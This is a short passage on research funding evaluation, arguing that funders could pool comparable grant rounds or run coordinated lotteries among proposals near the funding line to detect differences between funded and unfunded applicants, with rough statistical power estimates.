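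Funders would learn most by asking the same questions as each other. Five rounds the size of this one, analysed together, could detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations between funded and unfunded applicants, which is roughly the gap in the British data. When reviewers can't separate the proposals closest to the funding line, a funder could draw lots among them and record the draw. One lottery with 20 winners and 20 losers would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but several funders could combine their lotteries to detect smaller differences.
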